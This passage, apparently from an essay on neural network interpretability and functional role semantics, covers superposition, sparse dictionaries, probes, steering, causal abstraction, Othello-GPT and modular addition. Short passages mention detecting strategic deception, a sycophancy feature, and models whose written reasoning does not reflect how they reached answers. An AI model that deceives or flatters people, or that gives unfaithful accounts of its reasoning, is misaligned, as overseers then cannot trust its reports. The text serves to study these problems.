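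| What the picture shows | Activations | Measured along dog, wheel, tree | After negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dog | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| a dog and a wheel | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, removing the negative numbers removes all the interference. With two present, each reads at half its proper strength. With all three present, the vectors cancel and the layer is in the same state as for an empty picture.

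This interference matters more the more often features occur together. If each of the three features appears independently in one picture in a hundred, only about 1% of the pictures that show any of them show more than one. If each appears in half of all pictures, 57% do, and the scheme is useless. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, enough for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. Any two of these directions interfere far less than the three in this example, but many small amounts of interference can still add up.

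Features in superposition are only approximately digital in Haugeland's sense. They behave like separate tokens when few are present, but interfere with one another when many are. This interference resembles the side effects that Cummins found in ordinary programs. If the *wheel* feature makes *dog* slightly harder to read, that effect is part of the computational role of *wheel*, but a role theorist would not want to count it as part of what *wheel* means.

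### Sparse dictionaries

Older methods for finding structure in activations, such as principal component analysis, can't find more directions than there are dimensions. If superposition is real, they will miss most of what is there. *Sparse dictionary learning* avoids this limit by approximating a layer's activation vector h as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where the d's are a fixed list of directions (the dictionary) and the f's say how strongly each one is present. The list can be much longer than the number of units, but for any one input nearly all the f's must be zero. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network with two layers. Its first layer computes the f's from h, its second layer adds up the directions to rebuild h, and training rewards it for an accurate copy that uses few directions. Researchers then look at the inputs on which each f is high and give the direction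 a label.

The best-known result comes from a 2024 study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, which used a dictionary of up to 34 million entries. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) describes one entry that responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers amplified this entry, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. Just under half of the entries seemed interpretable, though the interpretations came from Claude itself, and just over half of London's boroughs had their own entries.

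If the dictionary listed the network's terms, replacing the activations with the rebuilt versions should reduce performance very little. Sharkey and colleagues collect several tests of this. With its activations rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million entries, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. The performance of GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, fell by 10% with dictionaries trained on task-specific text and by 40% with dictionaries trained on general text. A linear formula could predict much of the error in the rebuilt activations from the original ones, which suggests that the dictionaries were missing something systematic.

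A longer dictionary copies activations more accurately, but in the extreme case it has one entry per example and explains nothing. Even a much shorter dictionary can list combinations as if they were basic. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, using six directions. A large enough dictionary might instead learn nine entries, one for each coloured shape. It would copy the activations well but obscure the fact that the network uses the same direction for red whatever the shape. An entry can also develop odd exceptions. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of an entry for words beginning with "e" that doesn't activate for "elephant" because a separate entry covers that word. A rule stated in terms of the "e" entry would fail for "elephant" even if the network's own rule about words beginning with "e" had no exceptions.

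The entries also depend on the text used to train the dictionary. Dictionaries trained on general text usually had no good entry for refusing a harmful request, while those trained on chat transcripts did, even though the network was the same. This difference is easier to explain if each dictionary is a useful summary of how the network behaves on a certain range of inputs than if it is a record of the network's own vocabulary. This was the evidence as of January 2025, and it doesn't show that every future method of this kind will have the same faults.

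### Circles, and pieces of the weights

Some concepts may need more than one direction. For example, a network can represent the months as points on a circle, with January at 0 degrees and each later month 30 degrees further on. October is then at 270 degrees, and adding five months, or 150 degrees, gives 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or March. Each point needs two coordinates because one can't distinguish all the months. April and October, for instance, both measure zero along the January direction. The position on the circle, given by both coordinates together, therefore serves as the term in the calculation.

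According to Sharkey and colleagues, cases like this have refuted the older form of the linear representation hypothesis, which required every feature to have a single dimension. Proponents have since restated the hypothesis to allow for features with more than one dimension. The change matters for interpretation because a list of separate directions leaves out how they are arranged. If we found twelve dictionary entries, one for each month, we would have the right labels but couldn't explain how the network adds five months to October.

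A formal system also needs rules. A dictionary of directions describes the inputs and outputs of each step in a network, but the weights carry out the step. One way to find rules would be to split a layer's weights into simple pieces, each of which measures how far the activations extend along one direction and adds a proportional amount of another. A piece that measured *mane* and added *horse* would closely resemble the rule "if mane, then horse". Any set of weights can be written as a sum of such pieces in infinitely many ways, just as 5 is 2 + 3 and also 1 + 4, so a researcher needs a further reason to prefer one of them. Sharkey and colleagues listed describing a network's mechanisms directly as an unsolved problem, and observed that researchers had studied activations far more than how weights produce them.

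A network might also have terms but no rules that apply to them. In *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, Smolensky (2012) described networks in which each symbol is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many symbols. Suppose such a network has to turn the pair (A, B) into (B, A). An ordinary program would copy A elsewhere, move B into its place, and then put A where B was. Smolensky's network can swap them by multiplying the whole activation vector by one set of weights. We can read symbols off the vector before and after this step, but the network never makes a spare copy of A. As Smolensky puts it, the network computes a symbolic function, but no algorithm over symbols describes how it does so.

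This is compatible with Cummins's account, which only requires an adding machine's inputs and outputs to match addition. But it is a problem for researchers who want to interpret what happens between input and output, because the steps they expect to find there may not exist.

### Parts that make sense only inside a program

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher, has argued against what he calls the *strong feature hypothesis*. It combines the strong linear representation hypothesis with the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both were true, a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network. Smith isn't sure that many researchers would defend this outright, but he thinks their methods often presuppose it, for instance when they rate a dictionary by how easily someone can label its entries from the inputs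 that activate them.

One of his counterexamples is a loop counter. A program that repeats an operation can keep a number that starts at 0, goes up by one after each repetition, and ends the loop when it reaches a limit. If a network kept such a number along some direction, the inputs that activated it might be a recipe, a line of poetry and a clause from a contract, with nothing in common except that the network would take several repetitions to process them. Someone who had only these inputs would probably mark the direction as uninterpretable, but knowing the program would let them say immediately that it stands for the number of repetitions so far.

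An adding machine that works in columns has a state like this when it carries a one from the units column. It does so for 8 + 4, for 27 + 15 and for 306 + 95. Someone who had never heard of carrying could read a long list of such sums without seeing what they shared, but the carry's role in producing the answer makes its meaning obvious.

These cases favour labelling a state by its role rather than by the network inputs that produce it, because a label based on inputs ignores what the state does next. The loop counter is hypothetical, though. Smith concedes that a language model may not keep such counters while it processes a single piece of text, but he sees no reason to rule them out, since that would mean assuming that these models can't carry out computations with many steps.

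Smith's other examples are closer to practice. In small language models, he found directions that helped a particular computation track whether a noun was singular or plural. The inputs that most strongly activated these directions suggested something more specific, so a label based on those inputs would have been too narrow for the directions' role in that computation. Smith concludes that we may not be able to define a feature once for the whole network. Another example is a feature for Arabic. Saying that a network recognises Arabic with an Arabic feature mostly leaves open how it does so. A feature that only detects letters will also respond to Persian, which uses nearly the same alphabet, while one that is sensitive to grammar may not. We could find out which kind it is by examining what feeds into the feature, even if we had tested it only on Arabic text.

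Smith also borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system can know something without having any part that represents it. A chess program may move its knights correctly without storing a statement of how knights move. It may also prefer one move to another because a search 200 moves deep led to better positions. The preference will show up somewhere in the program, but there may be no single state that contains the reason for it. Unlike the loop counter, which is a part whose content we could not find among the inputs, this reason is a content that may have no part of its own. The formal-system picture fits this case better than the strong feature hypothesis does, because the rules of a formal system don't have to appear among its tokens, just as no peg in peg solitaire stands for the rule about jumping.

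In a later review of his own argument, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident in it, and that the field had since moved away from the strong feature hypothesis. He still considers sparse dictionaries useful for exploring a network, as approximations rather than lists of its real variables. He also endorses functional role semantics, though not by name. He thinks functions give representations their meaning, so researchers should study the functions to understand the representations.

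### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Even a perfect list of the concepts in a network would leave out much of what we want to know. Chalmers distinguishes between concepts, such as *bridge*, propositions, such as that the bridge is large, and *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that the bridge is large or wanting it to be. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in an AI system, it might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. If it represents that a war has broken out, we would like to know whether it believes this or is aiming for it.

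Chalmers therefore argues for *propositional interpretability*, which means explaining what a system does in terms of its attitudes to propositions. His long-term goal is a "thought log", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record a goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, a new goal of making that move, and then the move itself. In a network, the attitudes active at a given moment would be in the activations. Standing attitudes, like your belief about the capital of France while you are asleep, would be in the weights.

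To represent a proposition, a network must track which concepts go together, as well as which are active. Suppose a model reads that Greg lives in Italy and Carlos lives in France. The same four concepts would be active if the two men swapped countries. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues (2024), who trained separate probes for names and for countries, and a further one to find which went together. This last probe relied on the fact that the vectors for a linked name and country share values in a special part of the activation space. Like the numbers on matching cloakroom tickets, these values don't describe the things they link, so a label based on inputs would be hopeless. Their role is to link each name to the right country.

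Attitudes depend on role even more clearly. Suppose a household robot represents the proposition that the front door is open. If this is a belief, seeing the door open should produce it, seeing the door closed should remove it, and it might lead the robot to leave through the door. If it is a desire, a stuffy hall might produce it, seeing the door closed should leave it in place, and it should lead the robot to go and open the door. Both states have the same content, so content can't make one a belief and the other a desire. Chalmers claims only that such states play very different roles in explaining action. A functionalist will add that this difference in role is all that makes one a belief and the other a desire. Even if the robot marked all its desires with a special direction, the direction would mark them as desires only because of what the robot did with the states that had it.

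This seems to be a problem for a theory on which role also fixes content, since two states with such different roles should differ in content too. The best reply is probably that one part of the role fixes the content and another part fixes the attitude. For example, the robot's belief that the door is open might lead it to believe that the hall will get cooler. If it merely supposes that the door is open, it will suppose that the hall will get cooler. If it wants a cooler hall, it can use the same link backwards and come to want the door open. The links that these attitudes share could fix the content, and the links to perception and action could fix the attitude.

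In early 2025, Chalmers found that no existing method came close to producing a thought log. Probes work for states that resemble beliefs, but they need examples whose truth the researcher already knows, and it isn't clear how to extend them to goals. Sparse dictionaries find things that nobody thought to look for, and most of these are concepts, but not all. An entry for sycophancy, for example, may mark a trait that the model is showing at that moment rather than a concept it is using. The reasoning that a model writes out before it answers is already in sentences, but it often doesn't accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

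### Does a belief need a part of its own?

We could accept that AI systems have something like beliefs and goals and still doubt that each belief or goal corresponds to a separate part. Chalmers grants that a system can have propositional attitudes without being designed with them as basic components, and that people may be such systems. He is also willing to count attitudes in a very broad sense, on which even a thermostat has the goal of reaching 70 degrees. In many thermostats, only the setting of a dial represents that goal.

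*A problem to solve before building a deception detector* makes a related distinction between algorithmic descriptions of how a system does something and intentional descriptions of states such as strategic deception. It treats features like the Golden Gate Bridge feature as mainly part of the algorithmic description. Knowing the algorithm in enough detail might let us detect deception, but only if we also knew which algorithmic facts constitute deception. Those facts could involve many components at once, including several that do the same job.

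Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that we also need to look at behaviour in a variety of situations. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and *accepting* it, or treating it as good enough to act on. An engineer may design a bridge on the assumption that every lane will be full of lorries, without believing that this will happen. Her belief about the traffic should change only with the evidence, whether she is designing a bridge or planning her drive to work, but what she accepts depends on what is at stake. A probe that predicts which statements a model treats as true could succeed equally well whether the model believes them or only accepts them. To tell the two apart, we would have to change the stakes and the evidence separately and see what the model does.

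Research on how language models represent truth gives some support to this worry. Friedman and Duede recount that one probe for true statements, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences containing "not". Bürger and colleagues later found two relevant directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that also depends on whether the sentence is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences cannot separate them. The researchers who trained the first probe had varied the topics of the sentences but not the grammar, so they mistook a mixture of the two directions for a representation of truth.

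But more varied tests of the model's insides revealed this error, so it doesn't show that behaviour has to come first. Behaviour can be ambiguous too. The chess program that moves its queen to f8 may want to win and think that the move will win, but it would make the same move if it wanted to lose and thought that the move would lose. Other games would help to separate these readings, as would checking whether the program's estimate of its chances goes up or down just before it moves. A state's role includes both what it does inside the system and what the system then does in the world, so a role theorist has no reason to choose between the two kinds of evidence. Friedman and Duede don't dismiss internal evidence, though they expect it to contribute less than behavioural evidence.

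### Domains without laws

The difficulties so far concern the network. In *Interpretational Semantics*, Cummins describes one that concerns the function the network is supposed to match, which he calls the *specification problem*. We can say what addition is without mentioning any machine that adds, and how bodies move without mentioning Galileo's triangles. In both cases there is an independent function for the system to match, which is the upper span in the Tower Bridge picture. Cummins suspected that there is no such function for much of what intelligent creatures do.

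Cummins gave clothing as an example of a domain without laws of its own. Clothes obey the laws of physics, and their prices obey whatever laws economics has, but for clothing itself there are only rules of thumb about what needs ironing or what to wear on which occasion. Cummins doubted that anyone could turn these into a program with a human grasp of the subject, and he mentioned Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's suggestion that experts in such areas rely on examples rather than rules. Recognising faces and finding one's way home may be similar. If so, an account of thinking as the simulation of lawful domains is incomplete.

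Neural networks make the problem more pressing because they learn from examples, without anyone having to state the laws first. Suppose a network trained on photographs of outfits gives excellent advice about what to wear. To interpret its internal states, we have to choose a function for the interpretation to match. If we take the function from the network's own advice, the fit will be perfect even if the advice is bad. We could use human judgements instead. Cummins expected that we might have to fall back on defining intelligence as whatever people do when they solve problems, but he disliked the prospect because such a definition doesn't break the task into steps that we could look for in the machine. Language models are trained on a precise task, predicting the next piece of a text. But that is a function from words to words, and matching it would not by itself make any state of the model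 represent a coat.

A defender of best fit could answer that we don't need laws. The reading of *a* as rain and *b* as wet ground depended only on a record of 100 days, and we could also keep a record of who wore what and when. This seems partly right. But the role of a state includes what it would have done in other circumstances, so an interpretation has to match it to what would have been true outside the network in those circumstances. The laws of motion cover falling bodies that nobody has dropped, whereas a record of what people wear covers only the occasions in the record. Customs also differ, so that mourners wear black in some countries and white in others. If we asked the network what to wear to a funeral on the Moon, it would recommend something, and there may be no fact about clothing for its recommendation to match.

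## How is the role of an internal component measured?

A state's role includes what it would have done in other circumstances, so measuring it takes experiments as well as recordings. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that networks suit such experiments much better than brains do. A researcher can run the same network on the same input as often as needed, changing one internal number each time and keeping everything else the same.

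### What a probe shows

Most studies start with a probe, which needs no intervention. Suppose we want to know if the first layer of a translation model carries information about whether a sentence is in English or French. We run the model on many sentences, record that layer's activations, and train the probe to predict the language from the activations alone. If the probe also does well on new sentences, the activations carry that information.

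Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes this precise with *mutual information*, which measures how much one thing reduces our uncertainty about another:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about a property Z, in bits, before we look at the activations h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty left afterwards. If Z is whether a sentence is French, and half the sentences are, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe that is always 90% confident, and right 90% of the time, leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The activations therefore carry at least 0.53 bits of information about Z, and a better probe might find more.

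But the probe is a separate program, and the network's later layers may do nothing similar. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) imagine a layer with two parts. The first part contains an accurate model of some aspect of the world, but the later layers use only the second. A probe on the whole layer would succeed, even though the information it found had no effect on the output. This could easily happen in practice because a large layer contains many accidental correlations.

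The information may also have been easy to read from the input. Harding notes that activations preserve most of what is in the input, so a powerful enough probe could compute almost any property itself. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. These have no pattern, so a probe that learns them must be memorising, and we should distrust its success on the real labels too. Li and colleagues suggest trying an equally simple probe on the raw input. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of facts such as which capital belongs to which country, so finding the same map inside a language model doesn't by itself show that the model learned it.

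Researchers therefore prefer simple probes. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can too. Likewise, information that a simple probe can read should be available to the rest of a complex network. But an adult may succeed where a child fails, so a simple probe's failure is poor evidence that the information is missing.

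### Removing, steering and swapping

We have to interfere with the network to find out whether it uses the information. Ablation is the simplest way. We set an activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and compare the output with the normal one. If the classifier from earlier sections stops recognising horses when we remove its horse pattern, it was relying on that pattern.

If removing a pattern stops a classifier from recognising horses, that doesn't yet show what the pattern contributed, since unplugging the computer would have the same effect. The damage has to match what the state is supposed to represent. Yetman argues that if a state represents parts of speech, removing it should make parts of speech harder for the model to identify. If the model only gets worse at telling dogs from horses, the state isn't representing parts of speech in that context. An ablation that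 does no damage is also hard to interpret, because other components may have compensated for the missing one.

Steering pushes an activation towards a chosen value. In a well-known early case, the developers of a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews found a single unit whose activation tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Li and colleagues recount that the network wrote negative text when the developers fixed this unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. Ablation could have shown that the unit mattered, but steering also showed how its value affected the sentiment of the output.

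A weakness of steering is that it can push a feature far beyond its normal range. In the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, researchers fixed the feature for the bridge at ten times its highest normal value, and Claude answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this to show that the feature is a cause of Claude's output as well as a correlate of the bridge. They draw explicitly on functional role semantics in asking for a causal role. Their reading seems right, but the feature never reaches such a value by itself. The experiment shows what the feature can do when forced, and we need smaller changes to find out what it normally does. Harding likewise warns that any intervention that moves an activation far from its usual values may produce strange behaviour, especially if many layers come after it.

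An interchange intervention lowers this risk by using a state that the network produced on another input. We run the network on one input, the *base*, and on another, the *source*. Then we run it on the base again, but replace one internal state with the one it had on the source. This also allows a more specific prediction than ablation does, because if we are right about what the state contributes, we should be able to predict the new output, and not merely that it will get worse.

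### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction*, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, uses this kind of prediction to test a whole algorithm. It requires a candidate algorithm with named variables, an *alignment map* that specifies which network states correspond to which variables, and a set of swaps to carry out on both the algorithm and the network.

Suppose a network takes in three whole numbers x, y and z and outputs their sum. We suspect that it adds the first two and then adds the third:

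S = x + y

output = S + z

We inspect the network and pick out a group of units in the middle layer. Our alignment map pairs their joint activation with S. The base input is (1, 2, 3), with output 6, and the source input is (7, 4, 0), with output 11. In the algorithm, S is 3 on the base and 11 on the source. If we run the algorithm on the base but set S to 11, its output is 11 + 3 = 14. So we predict that the network will also output 14 when we run it on (1, 2, 3) and give the group of units the activations they had on (7, 4, 0).

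We carry out the swap and the network outputs 14, as predicted. The numbers in this example are ones for which other hypotheses about the units predict other outputs:

| What the units hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| nothing that later layers use | 6 |
| x | 12 |
| y | 8 |
| z | 3 |
| x + y | 14 |
| y + z | 5 |
| x + z | 9 |
| x + y + z | 11 |

One swap could still succeed by luck, so researchers test many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of pairs on which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. This accuracy should be compared with a baseline. If all the inputs are random numbers from 0 to 9, the base and the source have the same value of x + y in 6.7% of pairs, and in those pairs the swap doesn't change the algorithm's output. Units with no effect on the later layers would therefore score 6.7%. Units that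 held only x would score 10%, because swapping them gives the correct output whenever the two inputs have the same y.

An accuracy below 100% can mean different things. Suppose our units score 94%, and all the failures come from sources where x + y is more than 15. Then the network seems to follow the algorithm exactly for most inputs and do something else with large sums. If the failures were scattered at random, it would be more natural to say that the network roughly follows the algorithm. The score is the same in both cases, so it helps to look at which swaps fail.

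The alignment map can also pair a variable with a direction. To swap only what lies along a direction d of length 1, we compute

new activations = h_base + ((h_source − h_base) · d) d

where "· d" measures how far something extends along d. In the earlier example, activations of (2, 0, 1) measured 2 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). If these are the activations on the base, and those on the source are (5, 1, 5), which measure 7, we add five times the direction to the base and get (5, 0, 5). This measures 7 along the direction, and nothing at right angles to it has changed. Researchers can use training to search for the direction that gives the highest accuracy, though the result means little if they let the alignment map become as complicated as they like.

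Cummins's condition for an adding machine compares two routes from the inputs to the answer. Causal abstraction also compares points in between, and requires the match to hold when someone intervenes. Because (x + y) + z and x + (y + z) are always equal, a machine that worked either way would satisfy Cummins's condition for adding three numbers, and its answers alone would not show which way it worked. The swap separates the two hypotheses, since one predicts 14 and the other 5. So a role-based reading can assign contents to steps inside a network, such as *the sum of the first two numbers*, as well as to its inputs and outputs.

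We can't expect a short algorithm to predict every word that a large language model writes, so Li and colleagues propose a weaker test that covers only one aspect of the output. For example, the unit for positive reviews helps determine whether the text is favourable, though it can't determine the next character. They also allow the algorithm to match the model only on inputs from a limited domain, and they suspect this is the most we can hope for with general-purpose models.

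### Conditions for being a representation

These tools measure effects, but we still have to decide which effects make a state a representation. Harding proposes three criteria as parts that different theories of content could share, and Yetman proposes four criteria meant to be jointly sufficient.

| Criterion | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Harding: information | The activations carry information about the property. | Train a probe. |
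| Harding: use | The network uses this information to perform its task. | Weaken the information, leave the rest alone, and check whether performance gets worse. |
| Harding: misrepresentation | An activation can be wrong about the property. | Correct the information on an input where the network fails, and check whether performance improves. |
| Yetman: information | The state carries information about the feature. | Train a probe. |
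| Yetman: exploitability | The rest of the network is able to use this information. | Keep the probe no more powerful than the rest of the network. |
| Yetman: behaviour | Using the information enables reliable behaviour to do with the feature. | Alter the state and check whether this behaviour changes. |
| Yetman: role | The state is one of the causes in the mechanism behind this behaviour. | Ablate or steer the state, as for the behaviour criterion. |

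It is hard to test whether a network uses its information about a property, because weakening that information requires knowing how the later layers extract it, and we don't. Harding proposes training several probes as stand-ins for the later layers, each as simple as it can be while still succeeding, and requiring that an intervention lower the confidence of all of them. One widely used technique finds the direction a linear probe uses, removes it, trains a new probe and repeats this until no linear probe succeeds. Researchers have found that a non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the property afterwards.

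When we change the information about one property, we also have to leave the information about other properties intact. Harding gives the example of a language model that fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Suppose one activation carries information about both which nouns are singular and how the sentence is structured, and the model stops preferring "waves" when we remove the information about number. The model may have been using that information, or our intervention may also have damaged the information about structure, which would have the same effect. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same answers before and after the intervention. Researchers can't check every other property, so in practice they choose a list, and they can compare the side effects with those of a random change of the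 same size.

Sometimes two properties are so closely correlated in the training data that no intervention on a state can change one without the other. Harding allows that it may then be indeterminate which of them the state represents. The horse pattern needn't be such a case, because we can show the classifier horses without the source tag, or paste the tag onto pictures of cars, and see which change affects the pattern and the label.

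Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a case in which the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we would change the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

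Swapping in an activation from another sentence can't easily show what would have happened if the state had been right, which was Harding's question. First, we would need another sentence that differed from this one only in the relevant respect, and such pairs are rare outside simple cases, such as changing "he" to "she". Second, we would have to assume that the other sentence's activation was itself correct, because a swap shows what would have happened if the state had been as it was in that sentence.

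Yetman leaves out misrepresentation, arguing that an incorrect representation can lead to success and a correct one to failure. A map of Toronto that is correct only about the highways will serve a driver who uses only highways, while a perfect map will reliably mislead someone who holds it the wrong way round. The second case has a counterpart in networks that is also a problem for Harding's test. If a fault in the later layers happened to compensate for a wrong activation, correcting the activation would make the output worse, and the test would miss a real misrepresentation. This objection to the test doesn't show that a representation could exist without the possibility of error.

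Harding and Yetman also disagree about how much a representation should depend on a task. Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time. Yetman replies that a map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, so whether it counts as a representation shouldn't change with each trip. Yetman's standard seems more useful for deciding what a state represents, because success on a single task gives little reason to say that the state represents *horse* rather than *tag*.

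Yetman's standard depends on how reliable the behaviour has to be. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT tended to say yes if the second sentence used only words from the first. By that rule, "the doctor saw the judge" follows from "the judge saw the doctor". This shortcut works on many standard test sets but fails on one that researchers designed to expose it. Yetman accepts that BERT's behaviour is reliable relative to the standard sets and unreliable relative to the one designed to expose the shortcut, and regards this dependence on context as normal in explanation.

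*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) compares Harding's criteria with a set designed for beliefs. The accuracy requirement in this set corresponds to Harding's information criterion. The set also has a use requirement, which the paper describes as easier to check for beliefs than for grammatical properties. If a model's answers get worse as its supposed beliefs become less accurate, that is evidence that it uses them. For grammar, nobody knows in advance what algorithm the model follows, so it is harder to say what correct use of the information would look like.

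### Mine and yours in Othello

Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2023), which began this line of research, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on millions of lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". The lists didn't mention a board, discs or rules.

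The next move that Othello-GPT ranked highest was legal 99.99% of the time. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, researchers trained it again without a quarter of the tree of possible games. When they tested it on the full range, its moves were still legal 99.98% of the time. They also trained probes to read off whether each square was black, white or empty. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) reports an error rate of 1.7% for these probes, which had to be non-linear because linear ones failed.

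Later in 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes did succeed if they classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. A linear probe for *black* would have to reverse its weights on the mine/yours direction every turn, which it can't do because its weights are fixed. A non-linear probe can combine that direction with information about whose turn it is.

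The probe for *mine* is simpler, which is a good reason to suspect that the network uses *mine* and not *black*. We still need to know the role to confirm it, because both probes succeed, so the information is there under both descriptions, and the later layers aren't linear as a whole.

An interchange intervention could test whether the component for square D4 means *black* or *mine* (belonging to the player about to move). Researchers would choose two games in which D4 holds a black disc, with Black about to move in the first and White in the second, then copy the component from the first game into the second. If it means *black*, nothing should change, because D4 was already black. If it means *mine*, the network should now treat D4 as White's and change its predictions about where White can move.

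Nanda and colleagues ran a similar test by steering. At each layer, they added a vector meant to flip one square from "yours" to "mine", or the reverse, and Yetman reports that the network's predictions then fitted the altered board. The rules of the game also favour this reading, which should count on a best-fit account of content. Whoever is moving, a legal move traps *your* discs between two of *mine*, so a network that uses these terms needs only one rule, while a network that used colours would also need to keep track of the turn.

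Role therefore favours *mine* over *black*, but it doesn't rule out closer alternatives such as *belonging to whoever moved two moves ago*. Players usually alternate, so the player about to move is nearly always the one who moved two moves earlier. The two descriptions differ only after a player with no legal move has had to pass, so we would have to test the network on such games to tell them apart.

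The board representation also explains only part of what Othello-GPT does. Late in a game, the network often computes its next move before it has computed the state of the board, probably because almost every empty square is legal by then. Li and colleagues (2025) cite the follow-up studies as showing that the network combines its model of the board with unreliable rules of thumb. A component that represents the board can therefore contribute much less to the network's output late in a game than early on.

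### Rotations in modular addition

The Othello interventions tested what the board state does, but researchers have traced a much larger share of the computation in networks that learn modular addition, which starts again from zero at a fixed number, as on a clock. Nanda, Chan, Lieberum and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small network with one layer of attention heads to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, starting again from zero at 113. The network saw the answers to 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

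Networks like this first memorise their training examples and do badly on new ones. If training continues long enough, they suddenly start to answer new examples correctly, which researchers call *grokking*. Beckmann and Queloz report that it was discovered when a researcher forgot to stop a training run before going on holiday. During grokking, the network usually becomes simpler inside, as though a compact method had replaced the memorised list.

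Nanda's team worked out the method. The network places each number at an angle on a circle, as in the earlier example of the months, and it uses several circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at an angle of w × a, where w is 360k/113 degrees. The network stores the sine and cosine of that angle, does the same for b, and combines them by a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

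This gives the position of the sum without adding a and b directly. The score for each possible answer c then depends on cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

One circle would hardly be enough to identify the correct answer. With k = 1, the number next to the correct answer scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer itself. With k = 40, the same neighbour scores −0.61, but other wrong answers come close to 1. Only the correct answer scores 1 on every circle, so it has the highest total when the scores are added. The network that Nanda's team studied most closely used five frequencies. Removing these five ruined its performance, while removing all the others did not hurt it.

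Finding the circles does not establish which algorithm a network uses. Later the same year, Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks for this task also place numbers on circles but combine them by averaging the two points instead of adding the two angles. The average of points at 90 and 150 degrees lies at 120 degrees, and later units can compute the sum from that direction. The average moves towards the centre of the circle as the two points get further apart, and for opposite points it is at the centre and has no direction. Using several circles helps, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another.

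A probe for the angle of each input would succeed equally well on networks that add angles and networks that average points, and both kinds give correct answers. They were told apart by checking whether the scores for an answer depended on how far apart the two inputs were, which happens only in networks that average points. The intermediate states therefore have different roles, and *the angle of the sum* is a good reading of them in networks that add angles but a misleading one in networks that average points.

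More recent work has looked for similar structure in models not trained specifically for arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three medium-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines several circles with a straight line for overall size. Their interventions indicated that the models use the helix for addition and subtraction. In the same year, Li and colleagues named the modular addition network as a case where an internal model might completely determine the output. They don't expect to find this in a system like ChatGPT.

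Even here, a component's role doesn't determine whether a point on a circle represents a number or a rotation. Numbers modulo 113 and rotations by multiples of 360/113 degrees have the same structure, like Haugeland's pegs and dominoes, so every swap that fits one reading also fits the other. Reading the point as a number connects it with the task, while reading it as a rotation explains why sines and cosines appear midway through the computation. Cummins would presumably say, as he did of Galileo's triangles, that the point represents both, each relative to a different target.

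### States that a model is ready to put into words

In all these cases, researchers started with a property or an algorithm and looked for states that matched it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) instead picks out states by what the rest of the model can do with them, and in particular by whether the model is ready to output them in words.

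According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the *Jacobian lens* measures how internal activations affect a model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For example, a small push along some direction might raise the model's score for the word "horse" at a rate of 2 in one context and 1 in another, and lower it at a rate of 0.6 in a third. The average is 0.8, so the direction generally makes the model more likely to say "horse", whether or not it says the word on a particular occasion.

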